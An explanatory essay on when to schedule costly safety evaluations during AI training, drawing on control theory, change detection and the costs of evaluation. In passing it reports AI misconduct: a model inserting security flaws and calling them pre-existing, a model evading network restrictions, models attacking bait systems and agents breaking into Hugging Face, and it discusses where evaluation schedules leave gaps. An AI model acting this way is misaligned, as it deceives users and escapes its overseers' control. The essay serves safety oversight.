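# When to run costly safety evaluations during AI training, and how far cheap measurements can guide the choice

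## The scheduling problem and its parts

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, and for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. A thorough test, called a full evaluation, is costly. The model also changes throughout training, so each result describes only the version tested. Evaluation scheduling is the problem of choosing when to run a limited number of full evaluations during training, and of estimating what the model could or would do between them.

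Suppose a training run lasts 100 units, where a unit might be a day or a hundredth of the planned computing power. At the end of each unit, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and takes a reading on a proxy, a cheap measurement such as a short benchmark score that may indicate what a full evaluation would show. The developer can afford 10 full evaluations. A fixed schedule would place them at units 10, 20 and so on to 100. If a dangerous ability appears at unit 31, the developer learns of it at unit 40, nine units late. An adaptive schedule, which reacts to the proxy, could trigger an evaluation at unit 31 if the proxy jumped there. But it could also do worse than the fixed schedule if the proxy jumped for unrelated reasons and the budget ran out early, or if the proxy stayed flat while the ability appeared.

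Training a language model usually involves two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. Each step produces the loss, the model's average prediction error, without a separate test. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a command line. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The average score, or training reward, also requires no separate test. The timing of evaluations matters in large part because the model takes actions during this second stage.

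### What a full evaluation costs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of current practice, describes tests that require very different amounts of effort. Automated benchmarks require the least. Exercises in which specialists test the model for a skill that novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as practical laboratory work, require more. Simulations require the most. In these, novices attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare their success. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run them for every model. Testing an early checkpoint can add to the work, because the model may need fine-tuning before even a simple benchmark gives informative results.

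For tests in which the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many steps, the first cost is tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models 50 million tokens per attempt at its cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A lower limit would have cost less but given misleading results, since the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. At $10 an attempt, 100 tasks with 10 attempts each cost $10,000. Harder tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's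 task, and billions for a week's work.

Published costs of full test suites range from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands. One pass over a single coding benchmark can cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in *EarlyEval* (2026), and a team must pay again each time it changes the model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that getting statistically credible results with eight repeats would raise this to $320,000, or about $36,000 per model.

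Yet training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, according to the same article. Ten evaluations at $36,000 each would add less than 1% to that, so computing costs alone cannot explain why a frontier developer would stop at ten. A large developer is more likely to run out of specialists and time than money, though a small one may run out of money first. The more demanding assessments take from days to a couple of weeks each, by the Forum's estimate. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers say they now have days where they used to have weeks. One of them needed unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each on the exploit market, for a harder cyber benchmark.

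### The formal statement

Let *t* count the units of training, from 0 to 100. The trajectory *x(t)* is the quantity that a full evaluation measures, for instance the share of a set of cyber tasks that the model can complete at checkpoint *t*. Nobody observes *x(t)* directly. A full evaluation at a chosen point *tᵢ* costs *c* and returns

*yᵢ = x(tᵢ) + εᵢ*

where *εᵢ* is the error of that evaluation, which comes partly from the luck of a finite sample and partly from imperfect elicitation (the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that bring out a model's full ability). With an evaluation budget *B* the developer can buy *B/c* evaluations, ten in the example. The proxy *z(t)* is free at every checkpoint but has only a statistical relation to *x(t)*. The developer must learn that relation from earlier runs, or from the few checkpoints at which it has both numbers.

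A schedule is a rule for choosing the points *t₁* to *t₁₀*. A fixed schedule sets them before the run starts. Under an adaptive schedule, the decision to evaluate at *t* can depend only on the proxy readings and evaluation results up to *t*. The best schedule depends on the dynamics, the statistical rule by which *x(t)* changes. A trajectory that drifts slowly needs a different schedule from one that stays constant for 60 units and then jumps.

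In practice, the problem differs from this statement in several ways. Danger has many dimensions, so *x(t)* is several trajectories that share one budget. The cost *c* varies with the checkpoint and the test. Some useful proxies also take substantial compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that automatically monitoring the reasoning and actions of the company's models takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power spent on running the models) being monitored. Loss and training reward take almost no extra compute to measure, but proxies closer to the behaviour that matters may take much more.

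### Two goals that pull apart

A developer may want to know roughly how capable the model is at every moment of training. The relevant measure is then the tracking error, the average over the run of *(x(t) − x̂(t))²*, where *x̂(t)* is the developer's current estimate. Or the developer may care only about when *x(t)* first reaches a danger threshold *h*. The relevant measure is then the detection delay, the amount of training between that crossing and the evaluation that reveals it.

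An invented trajectory shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that *x(t)*, on a scale of 0 to 100, rises by one point per unit of *t* during the first half of the run, reaching 50, and then by a fifth of a point per unit, ending at 60. The danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 60. Evaluations have no noise, and the developer spaces them evenly within each half and uses the latest result as its current estimate. The table compares three ways to divide ten evaluations between the halves.

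| Evaluations in first half / second half | Tracking error (squared points) | Average detection delay (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 / 3 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| 5 / 5 | 17.3 | 5.0 |
| 1 / 9 | 417 | 2.8 |

The score changes quickly in the first half of the run, so results soon go out of date, and running seven evaluations in that half gives the smallest tracking error. No crossing can happen in that half, though. Moving all but one of the evaluations to the second half cuts the average delay to a third, but the estimate is then typically off by about 20 points over the whole run. Even spacing minimizes neither the tracking error nor the delay.

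The relative importance of different mistakes also depends on the goal. An overestimate adds as much to tracking error as an underestimate of the same size. In detection, a needless alarm leads to one extra evaluation or a short pause, while a missed crossing may have much worse consequences. A developer therefore has to decide what its evaluations are for before it can judge whether one schedule is better than another.

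### Capabilities and propensities

The trajectory may describe a capability, something the model can do, or a propensity, something it tends to do. The two need not change together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a new model, Astra, was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then gave both models the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and planted bait in the surrounding systems to see whether they would attack those systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a developer's own test in one setting, and it compares two models rather than two checkpoints of one run, but it is enough to show that a propensity cannot be inferred from a capability score alone.

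Propensities can also rise and then fall during the development of a single model. Anthropic describes such cases in the system card (the published account of a developer's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. When users asked earlier versions to find security flaws in software, the model occasionally inserted a flaw and presented it as having been there all along. Monitoring found no clear instance in the final version. This is weak evidence of a real decline, because the behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's completions and a handful of cases can disappear by chance. But a test of the final version alone would have missed the behaviour.

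The difference between capabilities and propensities matters a lot for the schedule. An ability that appears at unit 31 and stays will still be there at units 40 and 100, so a late evaluation will still detect it, though late. But evaluations at units 40 and 50 will miss a bad tendency that passes the danger threshold at unit 42 and drops back below it at unit 48, and no test of a later checkpoint will reveal it. Capabilities can decline too. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Still, steady growth is a more reasonable first assumption for capabilities than for propensities, for which it is a poor one.

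Some safety claims need more evidence than ten snapshots could provide. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concerns models that covertly work against their developers. Apollo, a company that tests for such behaviour, wants developers to be able to state that training did not reward subversion and that the model never attempted it while the developer was using it internally. Both statements cover every moment of a period, so most of the evidence for them has to come from continuous monitoring, though full evaluations can contribute.

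### Testing during the run and testing saved checkpoints

Since the developer keeps every checkpoint, it can also evaluate after training has ended, when it can choose which checkpoints to test far more efficiently. Suppose that a capability only rises, evaluations have no noise, and the final checkpoint is over the threshold. The developer can test checkpoint 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the interval until it finds the crossing. With 100 checkpoints, this takes at most seven further evaluations. A live schedule cannot use this method, because checkpoint 75 does not exist yet at unit 50.

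Researchers use saved checkpoints to study how abilities develop. The 16 public Pythia models have 154 checkpoints each, 2,464 in all, and Hugging Face cites a warning from Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating them may cost more than the pre-training did. Such studies can explain when and perhaps why a behaviour arose, and they can inform the decision to release a model if they finish beforehand, but they cannot prevent what the model did at unit 31.

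Live evaluation has its own lag. If a unit is a day and a full evaluation takes a week, the result for checkpoint 30 arrives at unit 37, when further training has already changed the model. The developer can pause training while it waits, or use automated measurements to check that the model has changed little since the tested checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring the second option, but that the techniques are not yet reliable.

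### Why the time before release matters

Some risks arise almost entirely after release, and for these, one thorough evaluation of the final checkpoint would nearly suffice. A novice who wants help with a weapon, for example, generally needs a publicly available model, and the Forum accepts that developers can deal with this risk near the release date. It considers other abilities dangerous before release, including acting autonomously, deceiving testers, and anything that would give a sophisticated adversary reason to steal the weights.

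Developers use their models as coding agents inside the company well before release, and the models already act through tools during reinforcement learning. Anthropic used software to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet, where it could download data that gave it a shortcut through the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task.

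In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, since the problem arose much earlier in development. The incident also shows that a full evaluation can itself be hazardous. The model is prompted to show its most dangerous abilities, often with access to tools, so an extra evaluation may add risk as well as information. OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run for longer. A developer that learns of a problem during training can still pause in this way.

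For one check at the start of internal use, Anthropic kept the first deployable version of Claude Mythos Preview away from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. These found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The check came at a sensible point in development but was too light to find the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later through monitored internal use. Anthropic's explanation is that many of the worst behaviours are rare, that its automated tester struggles to simulate very long working sessions, and that the one-day limit focused attention on the most blatant failures.

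## Theory when the dynamics are known

If the developer knows the dynamics, choosing when to run evaluations is a mathematical problem, even though the trajectory is hidden. Engineers have studied such problems since the 1960s for radar, battery-powered sensors and factory inspection, where measurements also use limited resources. Their results describe idealized systems, so their reasoning applies to AI training better than their numbers do.

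### Tracking a random walk

The simplest useful model of a trajectory is a random walk. In each unit of training, *x(t)* changes by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, independent of earlier changes. Because the mean change is zero, the best estimate of *x(t)* after a noiseless evaluation is the latest result. The variances of independent changes add, so the expected squared error *s* units after the evaluation is *σ²s*. Over a gap of *h* units between evaluations, this error rises linearly from 0 to *σ²h*, averaging *σ²h/2*.

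Now let the spread vary over the run in a way the developer knows beforehand, and write it *σ(t)*. Let *n(t)* be the density of evaluations, the number per unit around time *t*, so that the local gap is *1/n(t)*. Over a run of *T* units with *N* evaluations, the expected error adds up to

*E = ∫ σ(t)² / (2n(t)) dt*, where *∫ n(t) dt = N*.

At the best schedule, moving a little of the budget from one stretch of training to another cannot reduce the summed error. A little extra density must therefore reduce the error equally everywhere. That reduction is *σ(t)²/(2n(t)²)*, which is the same everywhere only if the density of evaluations, *n(t)*, is proportional to the standard deviation of the changes, *σ(t)*. The summed error is then *(∫σ dt)²/(2N)*, compared with *T∫σ² dt/(2N)* for even spacing.

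As an example, a run lasts 100 units and has ten noiseless evaluations, and *σ* is 10 for one stretch of 10 units and 1 for the other 90.

| Schedule | Evaluations, fast / slow | Gap in units, fast / slow | Summed error, fast / slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 1 / 9 | 10 / 10 | 5,000 / 450 | 5,450 |
| Density proportional to *σ* | 5.3 / 4.7 | 1.9 / 19 | 950 / 855 | 1,805 |

The best schedule puts about 5.3 of the ten evaluations into the fast stretch, which is a tenth of the run, and cuts the error to a third. Variance builds up 100 times as fast in that stretch, but the evaluations are only ten times as dense, because each additional evaluation there removes less error than the one before.

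The formula in this illustration averages over where the gaps fall and allows fractions of an evaluation, while a real schedule has to use whole ones. The loss from rounding can be tiny. For example, if the fast stretch comes first, five evaluations at intervals of 2 units followed by five at intervals of 18 give a total of 1,810. A much bigger assumption is that the developer knows when the fast stretch will come.

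The proportional rule is also specific to the random walk. The earlier example was a steady climb, five times as fast in the first half of the run as in the second. In that case, the error of the latest result grows with the square of the elapsed time, and the same argument gives an evaluation density proportional to the speed raised to the power two-thirds. This puts about 7.5 evaluations in the first half and 2.5 in the second, close to the 7 and 3 that did best in that example's table. For a random walk with the same ratio of spreads, the proportional rule gives 8.3 and 1.7.

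### Why results do not change the schedule

For one large class of systems, a developer gains nothing by adjusting a measurement schedule as results arrive. Meier, Peschon and Dressler (1967) showed in *Optimal control of measurement subsystems* that an engineer can work out the best measurements for these systems before taking any. The systems are linear (the next state is a fixed multiple of the current one plus a random disturbance), their disturbances and measurement errors are Gaussian (bell-curve), and the penalty grows with the square of the error.

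The equations for a single quantity show why. Let each step multiply the state by *f* and add a disturbance of variance *q*, and let each measurement have an error of variance *r*. If *P* is the variance of the error in the current estimate, then

- over a step without a measurement, *P* becomes *f²P + q*;
- at a measurement, *P* becomes *Pr/(P + r)*.

The measured value appears in neither line, so a surprising result leaves the same uncertainty as an expected one, although it moves the estimate further. The tracking error is the average of *P* over the run, so the developer can calculate it for every candidate schedule before the run begins and pick the one with the smallest error.

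A year earlier, the same group had worked through a small example in *Research on the Design of Adaptive Control Systems* (Peschon, Dressler and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA. They placed two measurements in a short sequence of steps, with *f* = 0.9 and *r* = 1. Without any disturbance, it was best to measure at the first two opportunities, because early knowledge does not go out of date and improves every later estimate. With a disturbance of variance 2 at each step, it was best to measure at the first and third opportunities. They found both answers by comparing the possible schedules on paper.

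When each measurement has a cost, instead of the total number being limited, the optimal policy is again a timetable. In *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Control with Costly Measurements* (2020), it is a constant waiting time between measurements. Each extra step of waiting adds error but postpones the cost of the next measurement, so the engineer should wait until the added error begins to outweigh the saving. This means measuring at every step if measurements are cheap enough, and never measuring if they are too expensive. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) examines for which costs it is optimal to make an expensive observation whenever the variance of the estimate passes a threshold. This rule also yields a timetable when the engineer can compute the variance in advance, though it may look adaptive.

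Even when a developer can compute a schedule in advance, doing so may be hard. The same paper cites a proof that, for many related Gaussian quantities, it is NP-hard even to decide whether some set of *k* observations would bring the error in predicting one of them below a given level. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. This is not a problem when scheduling ten evaluations of a single trajectory, but it could be when choosing among dozens of tests for related dangers.

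### What the proxy adds

In the Gaussian case, even a noisy proxy can reduce the error. Suppose that *x(t)* is a random walk with *σ* = 1 and that the proxy gives *x(t)* plus an independent Gaussian error of variance 30 at every checkpoint. With ten evenly spaced, noiseless evaluations and no proxy, the expected squared error averages 4.5 across the checkpoints. (The formula *σ²h/2* gives 5 because it also counts the time between checkpoints.) Combining the proxy optimally with the evaluations lowers the average by a third, to 3.0.

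Yet the best times for the evaluations are still 10, 20, 30 and so on, whatever the proxy shows. If the proxy jumps at unit 31, the developer should raise its estimate by the amount the equations give. It is then as certain about *x(31)* as if the proxy had stayed flat, so it has no more reason to evaluate. The proxy's accuracy can affect the timetable. If the developer knew that the proxy would become much noisier after unit 60, it would shift evaluations to that part of the run, but it could make that change in advance too.

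The proxy's readings can improve the timing only if they carry information that the linear-Gaussian model leaves out, such as the speed of change. If nobody knows in advance when the fast stretch in the first example will come, but the proxy immediately shows when it starts and ends, the developer can reduce the summed error from 5,450 to roughly 1,805. The developer must also know that there will be only one such stretch, because otherwise it could not tell how many evaluations to use on it.

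When the trajectory can jump, the value of a proxy reading can change how uncertain the developer is, which cannot happen in the linear-Gaussian model. Suppose the trajectory is flat except for a possible jump of 20 points, and the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the jump has already happened. The expected squared error of its best estimate is then about 4. If a proxy reading raises that chance to 50%, the expected squared error rises to 100, and an evaluation becomes about 25 times as valuable.

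Even for a Gaussian random walk, nearness to a danger threshold matters when the goal is to reduce detection delay rather than squared error. If *σ* = 1 and the threshold is 50, the chance of a crossing within the next ten units is negligible from a current value of 30 but about 53% from 48. A developer that wants to detect the crossing should therefore evaluate rarely in the first case and often in the second. This requires a rough idea of the level, which a proxy can provide.

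### Event-triggered sampling

Control engineering also contains a well-known result that seems to favour triggers much more strongly. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, took a random walk whose variance grows by one per unit of time, and a controller that can push it back to zero. If the controller acts every *h* units, the variance averages *h/2*, as in the formula above. If it acts only when the walk has strayed a distance *d* from zero, the average time between actions is *d²* and the variance averages *d²/6*. With *d²* equal to *h*, both methods act equally often, and the triggered one leaves a third of the variance. (Against a conventional controller that holds its signal constant between samples, the ratio was 4.7, but the authors attribute most of the gain to the timing.)

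The same arithmetic applies to estimation, since the gap between a random walk and its last sampled value behaves like a walk that has just restarted from zero. In this system, a sensor measures the true state at every moment, and only sending samples or making corrections is limited. The sensor triggers these actions only when the state has really moved, so the result does not show that a proxy trigger could cut the tracking error of ten evaluations to a third.

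Rabi, Moustakides and Baras (2009), in *Adaptive sampling for linear state estimation*, call this "push" sampling, in which the sensor has more information than the recipient and determines when to send data. In "pull" sampling, the recipient has to decide when to request data without seeing the state. Full evaluations are of the pull type, because the developer can't see how far *x(t)* has moved since the last evaluation without running another. For pull sampling, Rabi and colleagues cite earlier work by Skafidas and Nerode, who let a controller choose its measurement times while the system was running and found that, for linear systems, choosing them beforehand worked just as well.

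Part of the gain from push sampling comes from the times when the sensor sends nothing, because the recipient then learns that the state is still within *d* of the last sample. *Optimal Estimation with Limited Measurements and Noisy Communication* (2015) describes an extreme case, in which messages arrive with noise. Even a sensor that may transmit at every remaining step should sometimes not transmit, because knowing that the state lies in a certain interval can be more informative than a noisy reading of it. A proxy that hasn't changed gives the same kind of assurance only to the extent that it would have reacted to a real change.

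A proxy trigger falls between push and pull. If the proxy followed the trajectory almost perfectly, the developer would be nearly in the sensor's position but would have little use for full evaluations. If the trajectory is a random walk and the proxy equals it plus Gaussian noise, the trigger does no better than even spacing. Any gain has to come from using the proxy to detect how fast the trajectory is moving, when it jumps or when it is near a threshold, and the size of the gain depends on how often the proxy misses these.

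### A trigger with a floor

A few invented numbers illustrate detection delay. The run again has 100 units, and the trajectory crosses the danger threshold once, at a time equally likely to be anywhere in the run. The developer runs a full evaluation every 20 units, or five in all, and an additional one whenever a trigger on the proxy fires. The trigger gives an expected 0.05 false alarms per unit, or five over the run, which brings the expected total to ten evaluations. The trigger misses the real crossing 20% of the time. Otherwise it fires, and the full evaluation reveals the crossing 2 units after it happens.

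If the trigger misses, the developer has to wait for the next floor evaluation, which is 10 units away on average. The mean delay is therefore

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 units.

Ten evenly spaced evaluations have gaps of 10 units and a mean delay of 5, so the trigger cuts the mean delay by more than a quarter. If the miss rate is *m* instead of 20%, the trigger's mean delay is 2 + 8*m*, which reaches 5 when *m* is 37.5%. Above that rate, the developer would do better to ignore the proxy and space its evaluations evenly.

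The calculation does not count the evaluation set off by the one true alarm, which adds at most one evaluation to the budget. It also ignores false alarms that happen to prompt an evaluation soon after a crossing the trigger missed. The first omission makes the trigger look better than it is, but the second makes it look worse by a larger amount. If false alarms come at random and both effects are included, the mean delay is about 2.9 units, compared with 4.6 for an evenly spaced schedule with the same expected number of evaluations. The break-even miss rate then rises to a little over 50%, so the figure of 37.5% is cautious for this trigger.

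The averages don't show that the trigger has a longer worst-case delay than even spacing. Even spacing never leaves a crossing undetected for more than 10 units, while a miss under the trigger can leave one undetected for up to 20. A developer that cares most about worst-case delay may prefer even spacing at miss rates well below the break-even point.

The floor takes up half of the budget, so a developer that trusts its proxy might drop it, keep only one evaluation at the end of the run, and spend the other nine on a more sensitive trigger. A missed crossing would then go undetected for 50 units on average. For the mean delay to fall to 3.6 units, the new trigger could miss no more than about one crossing in 30. If greater sensitivity only reduced the miss rate from 20% to 10%, the mean delay would be 6.8 units, which is longer than with no trigger at all.

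The number of false alarms also varies from run to run. If they occur at random and average five per run, about 38% of runs will have more than five. In those runs, a developer with a hard limit of ten evaluations would have to ignore the later alarms or give up part of the floor. A fixed trigger level does not adjust to the remaining budget.

### Trigger levels that depend on time and budget

Dynamic programming solves this problem by working backwards from the end of the run. An evaluation left unused after the last step has no value, so at that step the developer should use one if it would help at all. One step earlier, the developer compares the benefit of evaluating immediately with the benefit of keeping the evaluation for the last step. Repeating this comparison back to the start of the run produces a table with the right trigger level for every combination of time left and evaluations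 left.

Imer and Başar (2010), in *Optimal estimation with limited measurements*, carried this out for a sensor that may transmit only *s* times in the next *t* steps. In their basic case, the values to be estimated are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. If the sensor does not transmit, the recipient guesses zero, and the squared error is the square of the value. Write *e(s, t)* for the smallest total error that the pair can expect. The sensor should transmit when the value lies further from zero than

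*β = √( e(s−1, t−1) − e(s, t−1) )*.

The difference under the root is the extra error to expect over the remaining steps with one fewer transmission left. A value is worth sending when not sending it would cause more error now than that difference.

With one transmission and two steps, the rule is to send the first value only if it lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. This reduces the expected error by 48% compared with choosing the step in advance. With one transmission left, the trigger level rises to 1.22 standard deviations when three steps remain and 1.36 when four remain, because more remaining steps give more chances of a larger value. With two transmissions left for three steps, it drops to 0.72. Over 100 steps, Imer and Başar found that 34 well-timed transmissions kept the total error to 20, which would take 80 transmissions at arbitrary times. Their simulations of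 500 runs matched this result.

Like the threefold gain, these savings do not transfer to full evaluations, because they depend on a sensor that measures each value before it decides. A developer can still use the same kind of comparison, estimating from the proxy how much a full evaluation would help now and comparing that with how much it would help later. If two evaluations are left, a moderate proxy signal may not justify using one early in the run, but it probably does near the end.

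More complex problems need more variables in the table. For a process with memory, where each value depends on the one before, Imer and Başar needed a third variable, the time since the last transmission. A developer would need it too, because an evaluation is worth more when the previous one is old. The developer would also have to add the current reading of the proxy, and perhaps the estimated distance to the danger threshold.

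Rabi and colleagues derived the exact best trigger levels for a continuous random walk with a hard limit on the number of samples. The sensor should sample when the error reaches a boundary that narrows as the end of the period approaches. They also tested the common engineering practice of sampling whenever the signal has moved a set distance from the last sample, and were surprised that it performed badly under a hard limit. This practice had been so effective in Åström and Bernhardsson's analysis because they fixed only the average sampling rate and let the number of samples in any one period vary.

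*Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling* (Trupin and Xue, 2026) applies the same idea to models that build up an output, such as a robot's path, through many small updates. Each update can break a hard constraint, and a resource-intensive correction restores it. The paper's scheduler corrects an update when its violation exceeds a level that depends on the step and on the number of corrections left. It achieved 71.2% of the benefit of correcting every step while using 75% fewer corrections. Trupin and Xue describe the main failure of a fixed level as using corrections too early on moderate violations, leaving none for larger ones. The scheduler's advantage over regular intervals narrowed when the violations were spread evenly over the process, just as the advantage of unequal spacing disappears when *σ(t)* is constant. Trupin and Xue estimated their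 levels from earlier runs rather than deriving them from known dynamics, and a developer with records of comparable training runs could attempt the same. However, their scheduler measures the size of every violation directly, whereas a developer using a proxy has only indirect evidence of danger.

### Detecting a change when observations are costly

Statisticians have a separate theory for detecting whether something has changed yet. In the classical version, due to Shiryaev, the observer takes a noisy reading at every step. The readings follow one probability distribution before the change and another after it. The observer updates the probability *p* that the change has already happened and declares a change once *p* is high enough. The aim is to minimize the average delay for a given risk of a false declaration.

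*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) adds a penalty for each reading taken before the change. Its rule sets two thresholds, *B* and a higher one, *A*, for *p*, the probability that the change has already happened. While *p* is below *B*, the observer takes no readings, and *p* rises only with time, becoming *p + (1 − p)ρ* after each step, where *ρ* is the chance of a change at each step. Once *p* reaches *B*, the observer takes readings and updates *p* by Bayes' rule. If the readings bring *p* back below *B*, the observer pauses again. The observer declares the change when *p* passes *A*.

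In simulations, this rule used up to 70% fewer readings before the change than Shiryaev's rule, with an average delay within 10% of his. It also did much better than skipping readings at random. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives a more conservative figure of more than 50% savings for Gaussian readings and moderate false-alarm rates, with the delay still within 10%. The two-level rule is not always exactly optimal. Banerjee and Veeravalli found exceptions, but only where a change was very likely at every step. They also proved that the rule's delay approaches that of Shiryaev's rule as the permitted risk of a false alarm shrinks to zero.

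The rule gives an adaptive schedule only if evaluations leave some doubt, so that an ambiguous result brings the next one forward, or if a proxy changes *p* between evaluations. Otherwise it spaces evaluations evenly. For example, let *ρ* be 0.01 and *B* be 0.2. Starting from certainty that nothing has changed, *p* reaches *B* after 23 steps. If a full evaluation without noise then finds no change, *p* returns to zero, and the next evaluation comes 23 steps later. Banerjee and Veeravalli mention a use of proxies in which cheap battery-powered sensors monitor a structure for months and switch on more elaborate and costly ones when something seems to have changed.

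These percentage savings apply less well to a budget of ten evaluations. They are relative to taking a reading at every step, so a developer that would otherwise take 100 readings would still need about 30. Averaging many weak readings also reduces noise in a way that averaging a handful of evaluations cannot. The model assumes that the change is permanent, which fits capabilities better than propensities. It also takes as known the chance of a change at each step, *ρ*, which determines how long the pauses are. If a developer assumed that *ρ* was 0.01 when it was actually 0.05, the probability that the change had already happened by the first evaluation would be 69%, not 20%.

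## Theory when the dynamics are unknown

The schedules above depend on knowing how fast the trajectory tends to change, and when. A developer training a new model has at best a rough idea of either. Some guarantees hold without this knowledge, and others need only an assumption about the trajectory's shape. If that assumption is wrong, the resulting schedule can do worse than evenly spaced evaluations.

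### The gap that every schedule leaves

If a developer runs *B* full evaluations during a training run of *T* units, the evaluations divide the run into *B* + 1 gaps, including those before the first evaluation and after the last. The gaps add up to *T*, so at least one must be *T*/(*B* + 1) or longer. With ten evaluations in 100 units, the longest gap is at least about 9.1 units. If the developer always tests the final checkpoint, there is no gap at the end, so the longest gap is at least *T*/*B*, or 10 units.

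Suppose the trajectory crosses the danger threshold just after the longest gap begins, and the proxy shows no sign of it. The developer learns of the crossing only when the gap ends. If the trajectory has dropped back below the threshold by then, no scheduled evaluation will reveal the crossing. The developer could find it only by testing a saved checkpoint from the period when the trajectory was above the threshold.

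Adaptive schedules have the same limit. If the proxy stays flat and every evaluation returns the same low score, an adaptive rule follows one fixed timetable. That timetable, like any other, has a gap of at least *T*/(*B* + 1), and the crossing can fall in that gap.

Random timing removes fixed blind spots, although it does not shorten the gap between evaluations. Evaluations at units 40 and 50 are certain to miss the bad tendency in the earlier example, which lasts from unit 42 to unit 48. If the developer still evaluates every ten units but picks the first evaluation at random from units 1 to 10, it has a 60% chance of catching any episode that covers six checkpoints, wherever in the run it occurs.

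### What a speed limit would guarantee

A developer could say much more if it knew that the trajectory never moves faster than *v* points per unit. If two noiseless evaluations *g* units apart return *a* and *b*, the trajectory can't have risen above

*(a + b + vg)/2*

between them. It would reach that height by climbing at full speed from *a* and then falling at full speed to *b*. With *v* = 1, a gap of 10 units and two results of 40, the highest possible value is 45. If the danger threshold is 50, the developer can rule out even a brief crossing. The guarantee for the future is weaker, because there is no second result yet. Ten units after a result of 40, the trajectory could already be at 50.

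The speed limit also gives an adaptive schedule that never misses a crossing. After each result, the developer divides the distance to the threshold by *v* and evaluates again within that time. With a threshold of 50 and *v* = 1, the developer can wait 20 units after a result of 30 but only 5 after a result of 45. However, this schedule puts no useful upper limit on the number of evaluations. A model that hovers at 49 needs a full evaluation at every unit, which would use up a budget of ten evaluations within ten units.

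The larger difficulty is finding *v*. If evaluations are ten units apart, a jump of 20 points within one unit looks like a climb of 2 points per unit, so a limit based on sparse records can be ten times too low. But if the developer allows for such a jump by setting *v* to 20, the upper bound between two results of 40 rises to 140, which rules out no score on a 100-point scale.

### Adaptive choice in the worst case

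Mathematicians have long studied whether an algorithm can reconstruct an unknown function from a few measurements more accurately if it chooses each measurement based on the previous ones. They call this the adaption problem. Kon and Novak (1990), in *The adaption problem for approximating linear operators*, cite a 1971 paper by Bakhvalov, and Traub and Woźniakowski later developed the theory. For a large class of problems, adaptive choice hardly helps in the worst case, reducing the error by a factor of at most two (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024, *On the power of adaption and randomization*).

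The theorem's two main conditions are that the set of trajectories the developer considers possible is convex and symmetric. Convex means that any weighted average of two possible trajectories is also possible, and symmetric means that the mirror image of any possible trajectory is possible too. If *x(t)* is the departure from the developer's forecast, symmetry means that the model could fall short of the forecast in every way that it could exceed it. The measurements and the quantity to be estimated must also be linear in the trajectory, which is true of noiseless scores and of the trajectory itself.

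To prove this, take any adaptive method and consider the points it would choose if every result were zero. Let *r* be the furthest that a possible trajectory can stray from zero while being zero at all those points. The method gets only zeros from both this trajectory and its negative, so it gives the same estimate for both and is wrong by at least *r* for one of them.

*Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) uses those same points as a fixed schedule. If two possible trajectories agree at every point, half of their difference is also a possible trajectory, by convexity and symmetry, and it is zero at every point. The two trajectories are therefore at most 2*r* apart. Any possible trajectory that fits the results can then serve as an estimate with an error of at most 2*r*, twice the minimum error of the adaptive method.

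For example, suppose the speed limit *v* is 1 and the developer reconstructs the trajectory after the run from ten noiseless evaluations. However the developer chooses their times, some moment in the run is at least 5 units from every evaluation. If all ten results are zero, the trajectory at that moment could be 5 or −5, so no method can guarantee an error below 5. Fixed evaluations at units 5, 15 and so on to 95 guarantee an error of at most 5, so choosing the times adaptively cannot improve this guarantee.

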